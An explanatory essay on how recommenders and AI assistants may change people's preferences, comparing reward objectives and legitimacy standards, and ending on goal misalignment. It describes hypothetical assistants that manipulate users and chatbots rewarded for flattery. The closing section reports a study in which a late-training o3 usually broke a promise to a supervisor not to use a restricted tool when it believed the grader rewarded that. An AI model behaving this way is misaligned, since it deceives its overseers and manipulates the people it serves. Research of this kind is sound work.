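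Personalised recommendations can narrow the range of what each person listens to while widening the range across a group. Suppose four people see a list of popular podcasts, and each splits their time equally between comedy and news. Each person's listening has an entropy of 0.69, and the group covers two categories. With personalised lists, one listens only to comedy, one to news, one to sport and one to true crime. Each person's entropy falls to zero, while the group now covers four categories.

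A recommender can also make each person's listening more varied while making the group's less varied, as when four people who each listen to a different podcast are all led to the same two. Holtz and colleagues cite an earlier experiment, by Lee and Hosanagar, in which a recommender reduced variety across people without reducing it for individuals. The measured effect also depends on what researchers count. In the Netflix experiment by Aridor and colleagues, better recommendations led subscribers to play 1.2% more distinct titles each, but a person can watch more titles without watching more kinds of title.

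Most of the change in listening on Spotify seems to reflect the options people were shown rather than a change in their tastes. The differences between the groups shrank quickly after the two weeks ended, and some disappeared. The researchers tracked listening until mid-July, about eleven weeks later, so any lasting tastes the shelf had created for particular kinds of podcast should have remained visible.

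During the experiment, people with the personalised shelf also streamed 10% more podcasts from other parts of the app, such as search and their saved library, and their listening there was 3% less varied. Holtz and colleagues take this as a sign that recommendations can affect preferences. The shelf could also have had this effect by making people aware of new podcasts, since someone who notices a promising one there may search for it the next day. The exposure was very light, because the shelf disappeared as soon as someone played or followed any podcast. A feed that keeps adjusting for years might have a larger lasting effect.

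Observational data on music cover many more people but are weaker evidence about causes. Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, analysed the listening of over 100 million users. The songs people chose themselves were typically much more varied than the songs Spotify chose for them, and people whose listening broadened over time tended to move away from Spotify's choices. Recommendations may have been limiting what those people heard, or the people may have become more curious for some other reason and begun searching more. Some people may also have wanted the narrower selection, as when someone puts on an automatic radio station while cooking and wants an hour of similar songs. The data are consistent with all four kinds of change.

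### The sleep reminders that kept people up

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms ran a campaign to persuade people to put down their phones at night. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded friendly clips, mostly under thirty seconds long, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied 200,000 users, half of them from the 10% of users the platform had randomly assigned to the campaign.

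For users in the campaign, the platform added a fixed bonus to the ranking score of the reminder clips between 1 and 5 a.m. The bonus ended for each user once they had received one reminder. A typical user received about 400 videos a day, or roughly 3,200 over the campaign's eight days, so the campaign directly added at most one video to that total.

Late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. These are averages over everyone assigned to the campaign, though only 18% of them received a reminder clip, compared with 2% of the control group. If the campaign affected only the people who saw a clip because of the bonus, their late-night use rose by about 93%. That is a surprisingly large effect for one short video, so the experiment is worth repeating.

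The extra use outlasted the campaign. The table uses weekly totals, which give slightly different figures for the campaign itself.

| Difference from control group | Campaign week | Week 1 after | Week 4 after | Week 8 after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Late-night use | +13.8% | +6.9% | +5.0% | +3.6% |
| Total use | +2.1% | +0.9% | +0.9% | Not detectable |

The late-night figures are statistically solid throughout. The later ones for total use are on the edge of significance.

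The reminders increased late-night use only among people who were already up late. Among people who had not opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. in the week before the campaign, late-night use did not rise and may have fallen slightly.

### Discovered or created demand

Luo and colleagues argue that the platform had been underestimating how much some users liked celebrity videos. Because it seldom showed them such videos, it collected little evidence that could correct the mistake. The reminders happened to feature celebrities, and users' responses to them provided that evidence. After the bonus ended, the feed kept recommending celebrity videos to the users who had responded well to them.

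Their model describes this with two numbers between 0 and 1. A user's ideal share of celebrity content is $\theta$, and the platform's estimate of it, which is also the share it supplies, is $m_0$. The match between user and feed is

$$
A=1-(\theta-m_0)^2
$$

and people watch more when the match is better. New data with a weight of $\omega$ move the estimate from $m_0$ to $(1-\omega)m_0+\omega\theta$, but the platform changes the feed only if the estimate moves by more than some threshold. Luo and colleagues call the range below that threshold the "inaction zone".

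Suppose the user's ideal share of celebrity content stays at 0.6, the platform supplies 0.2 and the threshold for updating the feed is 0.1. Ordinary viewing includes so little celebrity content that the data from it get a weight of only 0.1. The estimate rises to 0.24, a change smaller than the threshold, so the feed stays the same. The campaign produces better data, with a weight of 0.5. The estimate then rises to 0.4, the platform updates the feed, and the match improves from 0.84 to 0.96.

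That last point is an assumption of the model, so the model can't count as evidence for it. On a rival reading, the campaign and the feed that followed created the demand. People stayed up a little later, watched more of what the feed offered, and came to like it or got used to it.

Luo and colleagues have good evidence that the feed changed. In the eight weeks after the campaign, games, anime and sport took up a larger share of it, and books, news and cars took up a smaller share. Categories gained more if people who liked celebrity content had also tended to receive them before the experiment. The change in what users were offered is therefore part of the explanation.

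But the details fit the story about celebrities less well. If the recommender had discovered a hidden taste for celebrities, celebrity entertainment should have gained the most, but it gained only 1.5% during the campaign and 0.6% afterwards, while games gained 3.9% in both periods. A simpler possibility, which the researchers didn't test, is that people watch more games and anime at 2 a.m. than at noon, so anything that kept them up would shift their feeds toward those videos. Luo and colleagues also report that the share of celebrity videos rose most for users who had previously received a moderate amount, as their theory predicts, but the differences between those groups aren't statistically significant.

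They also considered whether the clips had worked as advertisements. To check, they split viewing into what the feed offered and how often people watched what it offered:

$$
\text{videos played}=\text{videos recommended}\times\text{share of recommendations played}
$$

After the campaign advertising celebrities, people became more willing to watch recommended videos in almost every category, with no clear link to celebrity content. Such a campaign should mainly make people more willing to watch celebrity videos and similar ones, so Luo and colleagues conclude that the recommender got better at choosing videos within each category. A new habit of swiping through short videos at night could produce the same pattern. The researchers note that the campaign had no effect on live-stream viewing, which counts against a general fondness for the app, but a habit can be limited to short videos.

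The extra late-night use also faded roughly as a habit would. In the screen-time experiment, Allcott and colleagues paid people to use their phones less. After the payments ended, people kept 34% of the reduction over the first three weeks and 21% over the next three. On the video platform, about 46% and 34% of the increase remained over the corresponding periods. The payments lasted nearly three times as long as the sleep campaign, so habit had more time to build up in the screen-time experiment and should have lasted longer. Habit could therefore explain a good part of what happened after the campaign, but probably not all of it.

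Two more experiments would help separate the explanations. In one, the recommender would learn nothing from the campaign week for a random half of the users. In the other, both groups would choose from the same set of videos outside the feed, in the daytime.

| Experiment | The taste already existed | The clips created a taste | The clips led to a late-night habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender can't learn from the campaign | Extra use ends with the campaign | Extra use continues | Extra use continues |
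| Both groups choose from the same videos by day | Same choices | Campaign group picks more celebrity videos | Same choices |

The explanations can also combine. The recommender might have discovered a mild liking for anime and then strengthened it by showing more anime for eight weeks. Blocking the learning would then end the extra use, just as it would if the taste had never changed, and only the choice outside the feed would show that the taste had grown. Offering that choice before the campaign as well would help, because if the demand was already there, the people who picked celebrity videos beforehand should respond most to the clips.

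The experiment shows that people's options changed, and its results are consistent with a new habit. It provides no direct evidence of whether their tastes changed.

### Tastes that never form

In Luo and colleagues' model, a recommender can miss a taste that someone already has. In *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, the economist and novelist Samsun Knight argues that a recommender can also prevent a taste from forming. Knight starts from the idea that people need to hear an unfamiliar kind of music several times before they enjoy it. Enjoyment then rises with familiarity but, unlike interest in the simple drift model, falls once they have heard too much.

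His main example is hip-hop, which began at parties in the Bronx in the 1970s and took about two decades to become the best-selling music in America. He imagines a recommendation algorithm controlling all music discovery in 1978. It recommends hip-hop to fans of disco and funk, gets little engagement and stops. The algorithm correctly predicted that these listeners wouldn't enjoy hip-hop that month, but by no longer recommending it, the algorithm ensured that they never came to enjoy it.

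Suppose a listener enjoys her usual music at 6 out of 10. An unfamiliar genre scores 3 the first time she hears it and one point more each time after that, reaching 9 on the seventh. She loses six points of enjoyment over the first three hearings, compared with her usual music, and regains them over the fifth, sixth and seventh. If she hears the genre once a fortnight, she breaks even after about three months and benefits from then on. A two-month test would include only five hearings, which total 25 points against 30 for her usual music, so the platform would drop the genre.

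Knight identifies two ways for a platform to make this mistake. It may understand how familiarity works but judge its experiments too early, as in this example. Or it may treat engagement as a fixed measure of quality, ignoring the effect of its own past recommendations. Such a platform plays a good song until people are sick of it, attributes the falling engagement to the song itself, and never learns that a rest would restore the enjoyment. Its forecasts can be almost perfect as long as it keeps behaving the same way. Knight therefore finds that some random error in the predictions can make listeners better off over time, because it leads the platform to try unfamiliar music and play familiar music less often. Too much error makes them worse off, since the recommendations then carry too little information.

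All of this comes from a model. Knight recruited no participants and checked his results in a thousand simulated runs, as Dolan (2026) explains in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests*. The psychological premise has support outside the model, since Knight cites research from around 1970 on how liking rises with exposure and peaks at intermediate novelty. His claims about platforms have much less support. He says that Spotify's algorithm has become more cautious in recent years and that audiences have tired of superhero films, but he uses these as illustrations and tests neither.

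The hip-hop example only partly supports Knight's argument. Radio stations run by people largely avoided the genre for years, so accurate algorithms are not the only obstacle to new tastes. Hip-hop spread anyway because people heard it elsewhere, and listeners today can still hear music at parties. Knight's argument is strongest for people who find nearly all their music through one service.

The Netflix experiment, in which more accurate recommendations moved viewing away from the biggest hits, does not clearly contradict Knight. A less popular title can still be of a kind the viewer already knows well, and the experiment lasted 60 days, which is too short by his reasoning. A direct test would randomly assign some listeners to hear an unfamiliar genre regularly for a year, then stop recommending it and measure how often they looked for it themselves. If they did so more than a control group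 with at least as much information about the genre, that would be good evidence of a new preference.

### Twenty years of book ratings

If tastes take years to form, researchers need long-term records to study them. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (Rystrøm, 2023) used about 51 million Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018 to test whether it had become harder for people to change their preferences. This hypothesis is close to Russell's claim that recommenders make people more predictable.

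Rystrøm used a measure called *barrier to exit*, which Rakova and Chowdhury had proposed in *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems* (2019). It estimates how much effort a user must make before a system recognises that their preferences have changed. For each category, such as thrillers, Rystrøm multiplied each of a person's ratings by how well the book fitted the category, then added up the results to get a score for each period. He set the person's normal range at two standard deviations either side of their recent average. A person's preference counts as changed when their score goes from above this range to below it, and the barrier is the sum of the scores in between. If a reader's thriller scores were 12, 9 and 5 on the way down, the barrier would be 26.

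After adjusting for how many books people rated, Rystrøm found that the barrier grew by 1.8% a year, or about 43% over the two decades. Taken at face value, this result means that readers moving away from thrillers had to rate noticeably more of them in 2018 than in 1998.

But the measure can be calculated only for users who rated more than 20 books and whose ratings then crossed from one side of their range to the other, about 50,000 of some 15 million. These users were unusually active, and the sample would exclude anyone whom the recommendations had completely locked into a genre, as well as everyone who buys books without rating them. The result could therefore be too high or too low for Amazon's customers in general.

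The measure is also a doubtful guide to what the recommender does. Rakova and Chowdhury developed it on MovieLens, a film site where people rate films in order to get recommendations. On Amazon, people rate books largely to advise other shoppers, and the recommendations probably depend more on browsing and purchases. Rystrøm had no record of what Amazon recommended to anyone, and no comparison group without recommendations. Readers might have lost interest more gradually because there were more thrillers to buy. He acknowledges that he found no "smoking gun". The study measures how gradually people's ratings change, and any of the four kinds of change could produce that pattern.

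### How long the experiments lasted

The Amazon ratings cover twenty years, but the experiments are far shorter. The longest one to alter recommendations for what people watch or hear ran on YouTube for more than four months. According to *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a review of industry experiments, YouTube made its home page recommendations more varied, and more people watched at least one video a day. The effect grew over time. Viewers may have been forming a habit, or they may have kept benefiting from better options, and a count of daily viewers doesn't show which.

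The same review describes a multi-year experiment on the music service Pandora. The experiment varied the number of advertisements, not the recommendations, so it is not direct evidence about taste, but it shows how misleading a short test can be. The effects after a year could be more than twice as large as after two months. Two months is about as long as the Netflix experiment lasted and as long as Luo and colleagues followed people after the sleep campaign.

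Effects can also weaken over time. Those on Spotify faded within weeks of the experiment's end, and those of the sleep reminders shrank by about three quarters in two months. Whether an effect lasts seems to depend partly on whether something keeps renewing it, as the accounts that people had started following did on X. A longer experiment would therefore need to keep some people on the altered recommendations and return others to the ordinary ones, to test whether a taste lasts by itself or only while the feed maintains it.

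## Which preference changes count as harm

Even if a year-long trial proved that a feed had given people a new taste, it would not show that the feed had harmed them. Teachers and friends also change what people want, and most people are glad of it afterwards. Judging a change harmful requires a standard, but the obvious one is what the person wants, which has itself changed.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better. She tells it to refuse any future requests she makes for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food. If the assistant refuses, it overrides what she wants now. If it helps her order, her earlier instruction was pointless, since she gave it for exactly this situation.

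They then suppose that developers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. During training, it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than continually encouraging her to eat well. So it ignores her original request and supports a routine of unhealthy meals. Alice ends up truly satisfied, but her earlier self would have been horrified and might have called it manipulation.

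### Whose ratings count

Whoever designs the AI's objective has to choose which of a person's cognitive states, $\theta$, rates its actions. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, three of which have the same form:

$$
U=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta_{\text{judge}}}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})
$$

*Real-time reward* uses $\theta_t$, the person as they are at each step. *Final reward* uses $\theta_H$, the person as they are at the end, and *initial reward* uses $\theta_0$, the person as they were at the start.

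An AI that maximizes real-time reward benefits from turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. A *myopic* version looks only one step ahead and uses the rating of Bob's current self. It doesn't turn the original Bob into a conspiracy theorist, but if he becomes one for some other reason, it does best by showing him more conspiracy theories.

Final reward is based on the idea that people judge best in hindsight, but it gives an AI even more reason to influence them. Converting Bob scores higher than leaving him alone after just one step under final reward, but only from the third step under real-time reward. If the AI shows him a single conspiracy video, the converted Bob rates that step at 100, whereas the original Bob would have rated being left alone at 10. The satisfied Alice is the same kind of case.

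Carroll and colleagues compare this to how developers train chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers. People rate an answer only after it may have swayed them, so training can reward chatbots for flattering people, sounding authoritative or leaving out awkward information.

### Loyalty to an earlier self

Initial reward would protect Bob, and it would hold Alice to her diet. But even though it ignores later changes of mind, it can still give an AI a reason to cause them. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when he starts using the AI, the best policy is to keep him that way and, if he recovers, to convert him again. Asking him again every month might not help, because if the AI has kept him in one frame of mind, he will probably keep giving the same answers. Carroll and colleagues call this "lock-in".

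Initial reward can also give an AI a reason to change the preferences it serves. In another of their examples, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, but an AI assistant could motivate him. If he became a poet, he would dislike the life and rate every step at −10. An assistant that counts only his original wishes will still push him into poetry and keep him there.

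The example comes from the life of the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit (1984) recalls in *Reasons and Persons* that between the ages of 7 and 24 he wanted most of all to be a poet, and wanted to be one even if he later lost the desire. The desire then faded, though he never decided that poetry mattered less. He asks whether it still gives him a reason to write poems, and expects most people to find it hard to believe that it does. The modern Derek's case is harsher because he loses his desire by getting what he wanted.

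A milder form of lock-in could arise from an assistant that merely learns slowly. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a person with values $V$, an assistant's picture of those values $M$, and the values $E$ that would best suit the person's circumstances. Leaving out other people's influence and random variation, the model is

$$
\begin{aligned}
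M_{t+1}&=M_t+\lambda(V_t-M_t)\\
V_{t+1}&=V_t+\alpha(M_t-V_t)+w(E_t-V_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

The assistant updates its picture at rate $\lambda$ and pulls the person towards that picture with strength $\alpha$, while experience pulls the person towards $E$ with strength $w$. If circumstances change by a steady amount $v$ per step, the person's values eventually trail behind them by

$$
E-V=\frac{v}{w}\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)
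$$

With $v=0.01$ and $w=0.2$, a person without an assistant trails by 0.05. An assistant with $\alpha=0.3$ and $\lambda=0.1$ quadruples that gap to 0.20, although it never pushes the person towards anything new. If the assistant learned six times as fast, the gap would shrink to 0.075. Tomašev and colleagues assume that the assistant has this pull and that circumstances have a best-fitting set of values, so the model shows how lock-in could happen but not how strong it is in practice.

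### What the person would have wanted anyway

A compromise is to let people change their minds but ignore any change the AI brought about. The *natural shifts* objective uses the preferences a person would probably have had at each moment if the AI had done nothing, a policy that Carroll and colleagues write as $\pi_{\text{noop}}$:

$$
U=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\sum_{\theta}\Pr(\theta_t=\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})\,R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})
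$$

If Alice would have tired of her diet by March without the assistant's influence, the assistant may order her fast food then. If she would have kept to the diet, her request for fast food doesn't count, because the assistant's soothing produced it.

This objective still doesn't protect Derek. Without the AI, he would go on dreaming of poetry and not writing any, so the outcome is still judged by his ambitious preferences, and the AI still makes him a poet. The objective also treats whatever preferences a person would have developed without the AI as good enough. If a man would have drifted into gambling on his own, the assistant serves his taste for gambling.

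A stricter objective, *constrained real-time reward*, forbids influence outright. The AI may please the person from moment to moment, but only with policies that satisfy

$$
\Pr(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi)=\Pr(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})
$$

so that the person's preferences develop exactly as they would have without it. This protects both Bob and Derek. But almost anything worth reading has some effect on its reader, and in most of the examples the only policy that qualifies is to do nothing. It would also rule out a tutor whose pupils come to enjoy mathematics.

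Designers could instead pick one set of preferences, $\theta^*$, and judge everything by it. Carroll and colleagues call this *privileged reward*. The person need not ever have held these preferences. In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed aiming for what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Designers can't ask such idealized people what they want, so they have to guess. Even a choice that seems sensible can lead to a bad result. If designers choose the ambitious Derek's preferences, he still ends up a miserable poet.

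### A veto for every self

The remaining objective, which Carroll and colleagues call *ParetoUD*, avoids choosing between selves by requiring them to agree. If $EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the total reward that self $\theta$ expects from policy $\pi$, the AI may adopt the policy only if

$$
EU_\theta(\pi)\ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for every }\theta\in\Theta
$$

Among the policies that pass, it must choose one that can't be improved for one self without making things worse for another.

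Inaction always passes because it is as good as itself, but often no other option does. The original Bob vetoes any conspiracy video. The converted Bob hates being left alone, but he can't veto inaction. The set $\Theta$ contains every self that the AI could bring about, so a more powerful AI faces more vetoes. If it could turn a man into a fanatic, it could recommend a novel to him only if his fanatic self would also consent. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that a rule this cautious would often recommend inaction in real life too.

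Alice's case shows that "inaction" also needs defining. If it means that the assistant places no order, her first request takes priority by default. If it means that she has no assistant, she orders the food herself, and her second request takes priority.

A unanimity rule can also permit too much influence. In an example that Carroll and colleagues admit is implausible, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and always drinks one less than he aims for. An AI can frighten him about dehydration so that he aims for three and drinks two. Every version of Charlie would rather he drank two units than one, so the AI's policy passes the unanimity test. Yet Charlie rates his situation at −5 once he is frightened, down from −1 when he was calm.

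The table shows the best policy under each objective for Bob and for Derek. Bob starts with no taste for conspiracies, and the AI interacts with him for more than two steps.

| Objective | Who judges | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The self at each step | Convert him | Leave him alone |
| Myopic | The current self, one step ahead | Leave him alone | Make him a poet |
| Final | The self at the end | Convert him | Make him a poet until the last step |
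| Initial | The self at the start | Leave him alone | Make him a poet |
| Natural shifts | The self without the AI | Leave him alone | Make him a poet |
| Privileged | A chosen self (here, the original) | Leave him alone | Make him a poet |
| Constrained real-time | The self at each step, with no influence allowed | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| ParetoUD | Every possible self | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

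(Final reward probably makes an exception of the last step because the ambitious Derek then returns, and he approves of all the poetry.)

The AI leaves both men alone only under the two most cautious objectives. Under those objectives, it would also let the tired woman with the personal trainer app stay on her couch, since her ratings are the same as Bob's. Many people would want the AI to nudge her but not to convert Bob, but a rule based only on the ratings has to treat them the same way. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the right answer may depend on facts the ratings leave out. The most promising of these is how the change came about.

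### How the change came about

The researcher Nora Ammann proposes judging a change of values by how it happens rather than by whether the new values are good. In her account, a change is illegitimate if people can't direct and correct it themselves, or if something seriously impedes their ability to do so.

Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely and going to concerts until he enjoys it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Daniel could have stopped at any point, while the cult undermined Elsa's ability to do so. Finley has no view of jazz until a recommender supplies a stream of videos about it, and is obsessed a few weeks later. Ammann finds this case ambiguous. Finley didn't set out to change, and the platform had commercial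 reasons for its choices, but nobody coerced Finley the way the cult coerced Elsa.

Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, poses a dilemma about how people can direct changes in their own values. If someone's new values follow from the old ones, they are only working out what they already cared about. If the new values don't follow from the old ones, the change happens to them and they can't take credit for it. Callard's solution is that a person's earlier efforts can depend on the values they are trying to acquire. Daniel's early efforts make sense in light of the appreciation he is trying to acquire, even though he only partly understands it at that stage. Finley had no such aim, so their cases differ even though they end up at the same concerts.

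In *Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, Ammann applies her standard to recommenders. Like Russell, she thinks companies profit from making users more predictable. She considers the resulting changes illegitimate because users play no meaningful part in them, and because the ranking and the pull of some content make it harder for users to change course. She expects AI assistants to create the same risk. An assistant that has to guess what someone wants for dinner could make its guesses more accurate by narrowing their tastes until they always ask for a burger and fries.

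A researcher who had worked on the natural shifts approach disputed part of this in a comment. The researcher argued that making people predictable isn't always the best way to earn reward, since a system might gain more from users who keep changing their minds but enjoy whatever it offers. Most recommenders also optimize only one step ahead, the researcher added, so if they make tastes more uniform, they usually do it by accident. Ammann largely agreed and attributed the pressure to prediction combined with commercial incentives.

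By her own standard, though, it shouldn't matter much whether the influence was accidental, because legitimacy depends on what the person could do about the change. Someone whose interests drift because of a myopic feed may have had no more say than someone deliberately steered by a long-horizon system. The commenter pointed out that even a well-intentioned company would face the problem, because nobody can yet specify which changes are legitimate.

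The standard is hard to apply to Alice because its two parts conflict. Her first request was a deliberate attempt to shape her own habits, meant to stop her from changing course later. A delay would respect both parts better than a permanent refusal. If the assistant agreed to lift the ban the next day, she could still change her mind, but not just because she was hungry at that moment. Many participants in the screen-time experiment chose limits of this kind.

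Education is an even harder case. Small children don't choose to learn to read and can't easily stop the lessons, yet few people think school wrongs them by giving them a love of books. Ammann calls her account a starting point and names parenting and education as cases to test it on. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, she also argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate value changes nor prevent legitimate ones. An assistant that kept jazz out of Daniel's playlists because he had once slept through a concert would be preventing a legitimate change.

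### Asking the person afterwards

People often defend a change by saying that they are glad of it. Kanwal and Tran make this *reflective endorsement* one of five constraints on an AI that interacts with someone over time. They write $\tau$ for the whole course of events and $\theta_T$ for the person's preferences at the end, and require

$$
D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\theta_T)\le\varepsilon_{\text{refl}}
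$$

where $D_{\text{refl}}$ measures how dissatisfied the person is in retrospect and $\varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$ is the most dissatisfaction that the designers will tolerate. Dissatisfaction is high if the person can see a readily available alternative that they would have preferred.

On its own, this test is circular because it relies on the changed person's judgment of the change, which the change itself may have determined. The converted Bob and the satisfied Alice would both pass. The test has the same weakness as final reward, though the AI only has to meet a threshold. Kanwal and Tran's other constraints help somewhat. One prohibits an AI from increasing people's factual errors about matters that shape their preferences, which would rule out Bob's conversion if the conspiracies were false. But it wouldn't rule out an assistant that made Alice care less about her health without telling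 her anything false.

Endorsement is better evidence when the person knows how the change happened, has recently experienced the alternative and could go back. A former smoker who is glad to have quit remembers smoking and could easily start again. If Alice read a record of the assistant's soothing remarks, spent a month without it and still preferred her new diet, her approval would count for more. But the changed Alice would still be the one approving, so these conditions reduce the circularity but don't remove it.

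Parfit's discussion of past and future desires suggests asking why a person's wants changed. He imagines working for fifty years to save Venice and paying regularly into a fund for it, then losing interest because of a new passion. If every desire in a life counted only by its strength and duration, he might have to keep paying for a city he no longer cared about. He thinks people can reasonably ignore a past desire if they lost it by changing their minds about what is worth wanting, unless they regard that change as a corruption.

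Parfit applies the same reasoning to the future, using an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A young man who values risk and spontaneity predicts that in twenty years he will value security and status. Parfit argues that the man needn't give those future values equal weight if he now thinks them worthless. In Parfit's view, a rational person gives priority to the values they hold now.

On this view, it matters why Alice wants fast food. If she has decided that she worried too much about her health, the reason for her earlier request is gone. If she still thinks her health matters more and is merely hungry, her present values support refusing. But Parfit was writing about people deciding for themselves. An assistant that follows Alice's present values can also change them, and it might have caused her new opinion about health.

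The philosopher Richard Pettigrew gives less priority to the present. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), he describes deciding whether to adopt a child, knowing that parenthood might change what he valued. He suggests treating a person as a collective of past, present and future selves. The present self decides for the others and may give its own values a little more weight. But it owes something to the future selves who will live with the decision, and perhaps to past selves who made sacrifices for the present one. Pettigrew acknowledges that this leaves a lot of room in setting the weights.

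With an AI that can create new selves, the result can depend entirely on those weights. Suppose that Bob's original self has weight $w$ and the self that the AI would create has weight $1-w$. Showing him a conspiracy video, which the two selves rate at −100 and 100, is then worth

$$
-100w+100(1-w)=100-200w
$$

while leaving him alone is worth 10, since no new self comes into being. Converting him is better whenever $w$ is below 0.45. Equal weights would protect him, though only just, and an AI that could make the converted Bob a little more enthusiastic would tip the balance. Pettigrew's approach suits a prospective parent who has to choose some weights and will live with the result. It gives a company no authority to choose them for its users.

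### Limits on amount and speed

Kanwal and Tran also propose limiting how far and how fast an AI may change people, without first settling which changes are good. They compare a user's expected preferences under the AI's policy $\pi$ with those under a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

$$
\Delta_\theta(t)=d\big(\mathbb E_\pi[\theta_t],\ \mathbb E_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)
$$

Here $d$ is some measure of distance. A policy is acceptable only if

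$$
\sum_{t=0}^{T}\Delta_\theta(t)\le B
\qquad\text{and}\qquad
\Delta_\theta(t)\le\delta_{\max}\ \text{ for all }t
$$

$B$ is the total budget for influence, and $\delta_{\max}$ is meant to limit the speed of change.

The formulas don't quite match their descriptions. At each step, $\Delta_\theta(t)$ is the total gap from the baseline so far, not the amount added since the previous step. So $\delta_{\max}$ limits how far a person may end up from the baseline, however quickly they got there. To limit speed, the rule would have to cap how much the gap grows from one step to the next. The problem with the total budget is that it counts a lasting change again at every step. With a budget of 5 and daily steps, a constant gap of 0.1 is acceptable for 50 days but exceeds the budget on the 51st.

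Averages can also hide influence. If a feed is equally likely to push a user to the left or to the right, the user's expected position may not change, so the measured influence is zero. Comparing the full range of likely outcomes would fix this but would require much more data.

Choosing the baseline is harder than repairing the formulas. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention as the baseline in some settings and a human tutor in education, where an AI that never changed its pupils would be useless. They concede that no intervention is a poor baseline when a person is already on a course that involves addiction or violence, because a good influence would use up the budget as fast as a bad one. Feeds have no obvious neutral baseline, since random and chronological feeds also influence people.

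### One feed, several verdicts

Suppose that in January Tom likes a bit of everything on a short-video app. If he were choosing from a fixed selection of videos outside the app, he would spend 20% of his viewing on running. The app shows him more and more running videos, and the share he would choose rises by 5 percentage points a week, reaching 70% after ten weeks. He now trains five evenings a week and says he has never been happier, but he hardly sees his friends, who mattered most to him in January.

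This example uses an influence budget of 1 and a maximum gap of 0.3, with the gap measured weekly. If Tom's share would have stayed at 20% without the app, the gaps add up to 2.75 by the tenth week, which is over the budget. But perhaps the fair comparison is with a running club, which would have raised his share by 4 points a week. In that case, the gap never exceeds 0.1 and the total is 0.55, so both are within the limits.

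| Test | Verdict on the feed |
|---|---|
| Tom's own view in week ten | Acceptable |
| Tom's values in January | Harmful |
| Limits, compared with no app | Over budget from week six |
| Limits, compared with a running club | Within both limits |
| Ammann's standard | Unclear, as with Finley |

If a platform trained its feed to pass these tests, Tom's own view would be the easiest to satisfy, because the platform could keep changing him until he approved. It couldn't change what he valued in January, but judging the feed by those values would mean treating every new enthusiasm that kept him from an evening with friends as a harm. The limits avoid both problems, but only by letting whoever picks the baseline decide what counts as harm.

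A change in the app's design could most directly affect how Tom's case fares under Ammann's standard. Suppose that in week three the app had shown Tom how far his feed had moved towards running and offered him the old mix. If he had tried both for a few days and gone back to the running-heavy feed, his case would look much more like Daniel's than Elsa's. But the gap from the no-app baseline would be just as large, and his friends would see just as little of him.

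## How this compares with goal misalignment as an account of AI risk

Suppose the running feed did harm Tom. One explanation is that its designers gave it the wrong objective, so it pursued his viewing time instead of something he valued. That would be a small case of goal misalignment, the problem behind many warnings about catastrophic AI. Another explanation is that the feed gave Tom what he wanted, and that this clashed with something he cared about more. In this second explanation, the *conflict account*, the system serves a conflict that lies in people.

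### A wrong goal, pursued well

An AI system can acquire a wrong goal in two ways. Its designers may reward the wrong thing, for example by rewarding clicks when they want satisfied users. Or they may reward the right thing while the system learns something else that earns the same reward. In one well-known case, researchers rewarded a software agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Making the agent more skilful would help it run right faster but wouldn't correct its goal.

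A language model can learn a more general substitute. Developers train such models on many kinds of task, with an automated *grader* scoring the answers, and working out what the grader rewards works on all of them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, call this *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They looked for it in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training.

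A model that pursues the grader's approval behaves just like one that does what its designers intend, as long as the grader rewards what they intend. So the researchers changed what the model believed. They trained one copy on invented documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. They trained another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. For any behaviour $f$, they measured

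$$
\text{grader gap}=\Pr(f\mid G_f,D_{\neg f})-\Pr(f\mid G_{\neg f},D_f)
$$

where $G_f$ is the belief that the grader rewards $f$, and $D_{\neg f}$ is the belief that the developers want the opposite. A model that ignored both would have a gap of zero, and one that sided with its developers would have a negative gap.

In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

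| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time even before the researchers gave it any invented documents, so the 9% figure is more informative. The model kept its promise when it believed that honesty would score well.

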